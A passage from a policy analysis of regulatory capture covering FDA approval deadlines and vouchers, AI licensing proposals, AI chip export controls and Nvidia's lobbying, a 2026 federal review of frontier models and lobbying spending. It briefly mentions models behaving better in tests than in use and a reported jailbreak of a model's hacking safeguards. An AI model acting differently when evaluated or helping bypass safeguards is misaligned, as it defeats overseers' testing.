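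Other studies have not settled the dispute. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and also found more safety problems after near-deadline approvals, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Comparisons of drugs from before and after the 1992 law conflict. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* reports 26.7 new warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs after the law and 21.2 before, but does not establish the cause. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues found no significant difference in warnings.

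Even if deadlines made some approvals less safe, Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture would also require evidence that the public lost overall, even though many patients got useful drugs sooner. The deadline is also the same for every company in its class, so it gives no firm an edge over its rivals.

### Faster reviews for chosen companies

In June 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, began offering some companies faster drug reviews through the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The voucher promised a decision in one to two months, compared with the typical 10 to 12, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names 9 first recipients of 1- to 2-month priority review vouchers*. The company could use it only for the named product and could not sell it.

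A product could qualify for a voucher by meeting a large unmet medical need, but also by increasing US manufacturing or by offering "Most Favored Nation" prices, which tie US prices to those in other rich countries. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, lists the manufacturing and pricing goals among the programme's aims in *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025). The first nine recipients, in October 2025, included Merck KGaA, Regeneron and Sanofi. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that one voucher went to Pergoveris, a fertility drug, alongside a pricing agreement between its manufacturer and President Trump.

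By mid-2026 there were 22 vouchers. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, counted 10 for drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House (CSPI 2026). On 18 April 2026 Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency announced three for companies researching psychedelics.

For a drug that will earn $50 million a month, cutting review from ten months to two brings in $400 million sooner, so lobbying that raised the odds of a voucher by 2 percentage points would be worth up to $8 million. A drug company could also offer things unrelated to its drug's safety, including price cuts and factories, both of which the administration wanted.

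The strongest defence of the programme is that lower prices and secure supplies benefit patients, and that the criteria were public. A voucher also did not guarantee approval. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the usual review teams made their own recommendations, a council of officials discussed them, and the relevant FDA centre still made the decision. However, CSPI noted that many senior officials in those discussions reported directly to the commissioner. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS reported.

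Pricing was one of the criteria for the vouchers, so the White House deals with 10 of the companies do not by themselves show favouritism. Testing for favouritism would require examining the failed applications, as it did with tariff exclusions. Industry groups asked the FDA for more transparency about the pilot. The pilot also depended heavily on its founder, Makary. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reported that the FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026, although HHS maintained that the pilot was continuing.

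### The licensing proposals of 2023

Suggestions for an "FDA for algorithms" go back to the 2010s, but the idea reached Congress in May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed that models pass tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves, and that independent experts audit compliance. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked for an FDA-like system to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment.

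That July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them OpenAI employees, proposed requiring developers to get a government licence before deploying a frontier model widely, and possibly before developing one. They compared this to licensing in aviation, power generation and banking. Microsoft also lobbied for licences, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included them.

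Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two libertarian-leaning policy analysts, soon called the FDA idea a recipe for "technological stagnation". Other opponents argued that licences would entrench the companies asking for them, because those companies could afford the compliance staff and would help write the tests. OpenAI could reply that Altman's threshold would have spared small developers and that the agency could have refused OpenAI's own models. Altman's testimony is consistent with both self-interest and concern about safety.

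Carpenter's model implies that even an incorruptible AI licensing office would probably approve a developer's tenth application sooner than a newcomer's first, because it would know more about the developer. Shielding the office from lobbyists would not remove that advantage. The early-entrant effect should apply less well to AI, because it depends on separate groups of patients each waiting for a first treatment, while one general-purpose model serves many kinds of user. Familiarity may also matter less if each generation of models differs greatly from the last.

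### Where drug-style approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell examined the conditions that make drug approval possible and found that frontier AI falls short on several of them. Their project had support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

The FDA approves a particular molecule, but developers and customers can change an AI model after release by training it further or connecting it to other software. It is unclear how much change should require a new approval. Someone could also steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas an abandoned drug does little harm, so a regulator might have to license the training itself.

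AI models are harder to test than drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for harms such as liver damage and can measure them across thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI, and testers mostly look for those they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in use.

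An FDA for AI would also have to make companies comply. Even the FDA struggles with this after approval. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face no oversight on that scale. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules.

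Approval could work better if training frontier models stays so expensive that only a few companies can do it. Licences would then be enforceable, because the regulator would know whom to watch and the operators of large data centres could report big training runs. But the licensing office would also face the most pressure in a market with so few companies.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. Drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale, and more than half a century passed before manufacturers had to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter duties, such as registering models and reporting incidents, could help regulators learn what to measure. They also warn that under this gradual approach, the worst accident might happen before regulators have learned enough.

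The AI Now Institute is more encouraged by the same history. It does not endorse a new agency, and it agrees that the analogy fits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. It values the FDA's power to withhold approval. Companies that want to sell a drug will produce evidence before approval that later fines could not get from them, and the public learns how drugs work as a result. Large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The institute would ask AI developers to prove benefits as well as safety, and thinks that documentation rules alone would be a big advance. It also acknowledges the FDA's faults, including officials who move to and from industry and hurdles that weaken competition.

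In July 2024, the institute's leaders thought premarket enforcement of any kind was a long way off. The idea returned in 2026, with a federal review of frontier models and bills in Congress that would let a regulator block a release.

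## Export controls on AI chips: general caps against single licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that decided steel and aluminium exclusions, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 because US officials fear that Beijing will use them for military purposes and to train frontier models. Nvidia makes most of these chips, and AMD is a much smaller competitor. In January 2025 the government issued a general rule that capped sales to much of the world, then dropped it in May. Meanwhile, it decided on Nvidia's chips for China one at a time. Nvidia lobbied on both the general rule and the individual decisions, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two designs.

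### Caps for much of the world

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, came out on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It put every country into one of three groups, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies based in 18 allied countries could import chips there almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off. All other countries, including Portugal, Singapore, India and Brazil, faced caps.

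The caps counted computing power instead of chips. The unit, total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A buyer in the middle group could import 26.9 million points a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

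Larger orders counted against a national cap. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip industry, puts the cap at about 49,900 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, doubling if the country's government signed a security agreement with the United States. Newer chips would use up the cap faster. The same cap covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s, so one cloud company could exhaust it by investing about $1 billion.

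Big buyers could apply for trusted status to escape the national caps. To qualify, a company from an allied country had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in allied countries and less than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. Other companies could apply for a status that allowed them up to 320,000 chips in one country. The rule was general for small buyers, but the largest needed a firm-specific decision. According to Patel and colleagues, four government departments had to agree to each decision.

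### Who opposed the rule

Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home, so it had a lot to lose from the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against it before its release and failed to stop it. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, then publicly attacked it, objecting that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and that the controls covered technology already common in gaming computers. He also praised the first Trump administration, shortly before the second took office.

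The longest public case against the rule is *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), by the executive vice president of Oracle, which rents computing power to customers around the world. Glueck accepted controls on the chips needed for weapons of mass destruction or frontier models, but argued that the rule would regulate nearly all ordinary cloud services, which also use AI chips, with no consultation. Glueck also argued that it would shrink the chip market open to US firms by 80 per cent and hand it to Chinese suppliers. The 80 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Patel and colleagues, who found that most existing and planned AI data centre capacity was in the United States and allied countries and thought total chip shipments might hardly change.

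Trade associations joined in, as the survey evidence on general laws would suggest. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, warned that the rule could shift the market to foreign competitors, eWeek reported. The National Foreign Trade Council supported the rule's security aims and objected mainly to the process. TechNet, another industry group, later asked the Trump administration to keep some parts of the rule, including its country-based approach.

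Officials who defended the rule said it would still let American AI spread around the world, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The security argument for the rule was that smugglers were buying chips in unrestricted countries and sending them on to China, a practice Patel and colleagues also reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that favours AI regulation, had urged Commerce to issue a strong version (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*). Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and needs chips itself, backed the rule in April 2025 and asked for a lower licence-free limit.

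Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", because those companies already met the 75 per cent test and foreign rivals did not. But Microsoft had lobbied against it. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they could not rely on the United States for AI. A company can gain on its rivals and still lose if foreign customers turn elsewhere. The known lobbying opposed the rule, so the rule does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

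On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributed the decision to complaints from both the technology industry and other countries. The European Commission, which had objected to "second-tier status" for some EU members, welcomed the change.

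### Nvidia's chips for China

Sales to China were handled separately. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to be as powerful as existing controls allowed, and by 2025 Chinese AI companies were buying it in large numbers. The government could stop these sales by requiring a licence, then grant licences on whatever terms it chose.

| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Nvidia discloses that the H20 now needs a licence | $5.5 billion charge |
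| Mid-July 2025 | The administration promises licences for the H20 | Sales can resume |
| 11 August 2025 | Trump confirms that the government will take 15 per cent of the revenue | Access to China, at a price |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in exchange for a payment | A better chip to sell |
| 13 January 2026 | The bureau moves the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review | Licences possible, with conditions |
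| 19 November 2026 | Chip sales need a licence if a data centre abroad will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Harder sales to some overseas buyers |

With $5.5 billion at stake, a 2-percentage-point increase in Nvidia's chances was worth $110 million. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did much of the lobbying in person. In early April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) cited two unnamed sources who said the White House put H20 restrictions on hold after the dinner. One of them said this followed Nvidia's promise of new investment in US data centres.

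Huang's attendance at the dinner is documented, but any influence on the decision is an inference, and nobody established whether he spoke to Trump that evening. If the dinner did lead to a pause, it was brief, because less than two weeks later the government restricted the H20 and AMD's MI308 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had called for H20 controls since February, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivalled American ones.

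Before the July reversal, Huang had travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and cultivated allies in the White House, the *New York Times* reported. Citing two unnamed people, the newspaper also reported that Huang met Trump in the Oval Office that month for nearly an hour, with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, sitting nearby in support. They said that by the end Trump had agreed the chips could return to China. "I don't think I changed his mind", Huang said, according to Windows Central.

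Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead linked the approval to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare earth magnets. Both accounts could be true, since Huang could have made the argument for approval and the talks could have provided an opportunity to grant it.

The revenue share is the clearest case of bargaining. Trump said in August that the opening request had been 20 per cent and that Huang had negotiated it down to 15, according to the Associated Press's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). Chinese companies had reportedly bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, when they were stockpiling. On sales of that size, the five percentage points would be worth $800 million a quarter to Nvidia. The evidence that Huang won the reduction is Trump's account, and Nvidia did not comment on the terms. The company said it followed the government's rules and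 argued that America should compete in China so that American technology could become the world's standard.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the arrangement a misuse of export controls. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said it amounted to an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called it "legally questionable".

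In the H200 decision, too, the president's announcement came first and the agency's criteria followed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's own *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) both trace the January rule to Trump's announcement in December. Exporters had to certify technical and business details and identify remote users in countries of concern, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The day after the rule came out, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. An import tariff avoids the objection to taxing exports, but it raises money from chip sales to China only if the chips pass through the United States.

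Lobbying records would show little of this, because Nvidia's disclosure reports do not have to list its chief executive's meetings. Nobody could match a sum in those reports to the July reversal or to the five points. A study like the one on tariff exclusions would miss most of Nvidia's influence, and it would have only two important applicants to compare.

### The remote access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them from data centres in other countries. The bureau responded on 19 November 2026 with a rule that controls the sale of the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies with Chinese parents with more than 12 million points of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain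 a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which Johnson (2026) reported as new additions in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, much as the diffusion rule would have. The same document formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after Commerce had stopped enforcing it.

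This design combines a uniform threshold with a separate ruling on each sale above it, so companies can ask for a different threshold or for a licence. Morrison Foerster advised industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up linked sites, with comments due by 19 January 2027. It also suggested that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

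The rule's timing suggests political as well as security motives. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Huang had just resigned from Nvidia over reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person was a Chinese asset, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after Trump vouched for him. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies seldom disclaim their own rules in this way, and the bureau gave no reason.

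### How much the design explains

The diffusion rule drew opposition from chipmakers, cloud companies, trade associations and foreign governments, all of which faced large costs under it. But the opposition alone did not bring it down. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had made their case to the Biden administration and lost. The Trump administration was already dismantling its predecessor's technology policies, and it withdrew the rule during Trump's visit to the Middle East, where governments wanted more chips. The change of president and diplomatic objections may be enough to explain the withdrawal, even without Nvidia's lobbying. Because the rule was withdrawn before anyone had to apply for trusted status, we don't know how companies would have lobbied over those approvals.

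The shifts over the H20 and H200 all happened under Trump, so a change of administration cannot explain them. Between April and December 2025 the government restricted one chip, released it, demanded a share of the revenue from it and then agreed to allow sales of a better one. Trade talks are the strongest rival explanation. The April restriction came during a tariff war and the July reversal after a deal on magnets, and chip sales were one of the few things China wanted that Washington could grant quickly. Even if trade talks explain the shifts, the licensing design is still at fault, because the power to grant or refuse licences at will let officials trade chip sales for magnets, investment or revenue.

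The design of the controls most clearly affected what each side asked for. Against the diffusion rule, Nvidia sought relief that would have helped every exporter. Over the H20, Huang argued for one product and bargained over the share of revenue Nvidia would pay for a licence. The diffusion rule let officials bargain with foreign governments, which could double their caps by signing an agreement, but gave them little to ask of Nvidia. With the H20, they could ask the company for a share of the revenue in return for a licence. Such a payment does nothing to make a chip safer in Chinese hands, so this comes close to politicisation, although here the company got what it wanted.

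The evidence does not show that single decisions gave industry more success than the general cap did. The diffusion rule lasted four months and the H20 restriction three. The single decisions also weren't strictly about one company, since the April restriction and the July reversal covered AMD's equivalent chip, and AMD agreed to the same 15 per cent. AMD had proportionally more to lose, because China provided 24 per cent of its revenue in 2024, compared with 13 per cent of Nvidia's. Yet the best-documented bargaining was by Nvidia's Huang, and AMD benefited from it, much as Olson expected smaller members of a group to rely on the largest.

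### Congress and the buyers of chips

Nvidia's gains in China hurt other groups, and some of them have organised. American companies that buy its chips compete with Chinese customers for a limited supply. In late 2025 Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve US customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Security-minded members of both parties want tighter limits, arguing that more chips let China build better frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* makes the same point about H200 sales and adds that the licence conditions are hard to enforce.

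Lawmakers have tried to replace some of the discretion with statute. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate chip rentals directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Supporters say Commerce's existing authority over cloud services is unclear, and the policy institute IAPS asked the Senate to cover more kinds of service in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Oracle opposed the bill in *How we win* (Glueck, 2026), warning that it would put the United States in second place in AI.

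In July 2026 three measures aimed at China entered the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would limit sales of the most powerful chips. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies had responded by lobbying the White House, which had granted them relief before, to remove or soften the provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not be at the negotiating table.

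Huang's resignation and return made that harder. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that investigators were examining whether chips had been rerouted unlawfully, and that documents showed the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged Congress to close the loopholes. On 30 November, days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced expanded export control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

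On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the leaders needed. For at least 18 months, the package would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reported that leaders had not yet released the final text, but that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and Trump may have to bargain over this one.

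Unlike the bureau's licensing, a statutory ban would, while it lasted, stop Nvidia from winning an exception for a Blackwell sale by persuading the president. Any change Congress made to the class of banned chips would also help AMD. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review, so bargaining over that chip could continue.

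## The 2026 federal review of frontier models

US officials already had power over Nvidia's chip sales to China through export licences, and in June 2026 they began to use similar power over AI models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. These were the first federal decisions about individual frontier models, and Congress had not legislated on who should make them, on what evidence, or how a company could appeal.

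### The order of 2 June

Most of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer networks. In the one section on new models, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review.

The agencies had to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as finding weaknesses in software. The NSA's director would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" and help them choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days come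 before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer.

A developer can calculate whether a training run passed a compute threshold, but it has to ask the government whether a model meets a secret test, and the answer is a ruling on that one model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the secrecy also gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, noted that officials would now help decide who gets early access to a model and on what terms. A company could therefore lobby to keep its model off the list, shorten its review, or become a trusted partner for another company's model.

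The government's case is that defenders should get powerful models before attackers do. A model that finds software flaws helps both, so a hospital or a bank is safer if it can repair its systems before criminals have the same model. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and it creates a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute the repairs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead in AI. There is also a reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities worry officials most.

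Trump ruled out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that limit covers only the one section. Elsewhere the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could still use its export powers against a model. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the review unfair could not sue under it.

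Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump postponed the planned 21 May signing of an earlier version because he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft. This reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Mitchell described the May version as broader than the signed order, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two nearly identical. A&O Shearman thought the main change was to the period of government access, which earlier drafts had reportedly set at 90 days.

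A shorter window helps every developer with a covered model, so companies could ask for it together. If the calls produced the cut, it may have been corrosive capture, but Carpenter and Moss's definition would also require evidence that 90 days served the public better, and nobody seems to have produced any. A&O Shearman instead explains the cut as a compromise between the national security and anti-regulation factions in the administration.

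The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, says OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House. Google and Microsoft had agreed the month before to let the government examine their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A voluntary review puts little burden on these companies and might prevent a compulsory one, but they may also think it is a good idea.

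### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent it.

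Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, and said this was necessary to ensure compliance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that other developers consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

The public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. It said they had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company also reviewed a report that it believed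 had prompted the directive, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

Anthropic argued that its safeguards had held up through thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US government, and that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

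Commerce had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic conceded in the same statement that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. An official who saw a first flaw in the safeguards could sensibly stop access while experts investigated, because attackers keep whatever they have already learned from the model. That argument supports a short pause better than a ban based on nationality, since a narrow jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

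Anthropic then negotiated with the White House in private, according to the Cato Institute, which opposes pre-release vetting of AI. Digital Policy Alert records that Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, so it lasted 18 days. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department had first reviewed the security concerns. Fable returned with new guardrails that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. Cato complained that even then nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

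Anthropic did not capture this decision, which cost it more than two weeks of sales, but a rival might have. Cato says that another private entity raised the jailbreak claims but doesn't name it, and outsiders could not tell an honest security researcher's warning from a competitor's. More people suspect that the decision was political, because Anthropic had already quarrelled with another part of the administration.

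### The Pentagon's designation

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. The two had been arguing over the limits Anthropic sets on military uses of its models. In March a federal judge in California suspended the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" among the matters the company raised with the government.

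This episode comes closest to politicisation. Refusing a customer's terms does not make a supplier's software insecure, and a customer that dislikes the supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. The designation ended a purchase and also marked the company as a danger to other buyers. The best defence of the designation is that armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that might restrict their use of a system in wartime, whatever its reasons. That argument would connect it to the label's purpose, though the connection is a stretch.

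The quarrel gives officials a possible motive for the June restriction, but it doesn't prove that they acted on it, and different departments made the two decisions. The quick reversal is consistent with a genuine security review, but also with a bargain in which Anthropic gave something up. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 did, then officials treated similar products differently. Comparisons of this kind revealed the partisan pattern in tariff exclusions, but here there is only one pair of products, and Anthropic supplied the comparison.

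### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI delayed the rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6, and Cato attributes the delay to a reported White House request. That weakens the idea that officials were targeting only Anthropic. Still, OpenAI had backed the order and received a request, while Anthropic had fought the Pentagon and received a legal prohibition. The difference may be political. Officials may also have had no need to order a withdrawal, because GPT-5.6 was not yet widely available.

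An informal request is difficult to classify as capture or politicisation because it leaves little record, whereas a formal directive has a date, a legal basis and an end. If OpenAI complied with a request made by telephone, it had nothing to appeal, and its competitors could not check whether officials would ask the same of them.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August and some companies saw the text, but the government did not publish it and has since faced a call to do so. The framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models, which anyone can download and run. One argument for the exemption is that a month's delay would hurt small developers most. But the order's test is what a model can do to computer systems, and a cheap model that passes the threshold is as useful to an attacker as an expensive one. Open models are also the hardest to withdraw after release.

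The reported exemption may have come from lobbying by the developers it spares, from officials who wanted American open models to spread, or from a technical judgement that cheap models fall well short of the threshold. Nobody can tell which without seeing the wording. Companies that have seen the framework can prepare for it and suggest changes, while newcomers cannot. Under those conditions, entry-barrier capture would be easy and hard to prove, even though the exemption itself would help smaller firms.

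### Informal review against formal licensing

Cato dislikes licensing, but it calls the review "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is in some ways worse than an actual licensing law. Under such a law, Congress defines the regulator's powers, the regulator must justify its decisions on technical grounds, and a company can appeal. Under the present arrangement, Cato argues, officials need only find some legal tool, such as export controls or a supply chain designation, and nobody outside the executive branch can effectively question how they use it.

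The tariff cases offer some support, since political spending predicted relief only in the programme with weaker oversight. The June directive came from Commerce, which ran the better supervised programme, but the directive apparently lacked comparable checks. The chip cases are a warning against expecting too much from formal procedures, since the president bargained over Nvidia's revenue even though its H20 sales went through a formal licensing system. The important safeguards seem to be requirements that officials publish their reasons and face a review of them, and an agency can issue licences for years without doing either.

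Cato goes further than its evidence when it concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but Commerce restricted Fable anyway. If so, cooperation did not protect the company, and developers have a reason to cultivate officials personally as well as pass their tests.

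The government can fairly reply that an informal review is fast and inexpensive and doesn't require a permanent bureaucracy. A statutory licence might have kept Fable 5 off the market for much longer than 18 days, but developers would at least have known the rules beforehand.

### Did lobbying rise with exposure?

The theory of concentrated stakes predicts that companies lobby more when they depend on decisions about their own products. Anthropic spent $410,000 more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. If that money raised its chance of a favorable decision by 2 percentage points, as in the earlier examples, it would pay for itself whenever more than $20.5 million was at stake. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the restricted model, so the stake was probably far larger.

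The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the companies' own reports to Congress. They exclude the separate reports filed by the lobbying firms the companies hire. Anthropic's figures come from LegiList, a site that republishes the filings, except for the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's figures through 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial compilation. OpenAI's 2026 figures and Anthropic's second-quarter figure come from the Revolving Door Project and from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

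| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Q2 2024 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Q3 2024 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Q4 2024 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.20 |

The larger companies' totals are broken down less finely. The averages for Meta and for Alphabet, Google's parent, are based on nine-month totals and growth rates from *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025). Subtracting the nine-month totals for 2025 from the annual totals in Raw Story and Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives the fourth-quarter figures. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

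| Period | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2024, average per quarter | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| January to September 2025, average per quarter | 4.1 | 6.6 |
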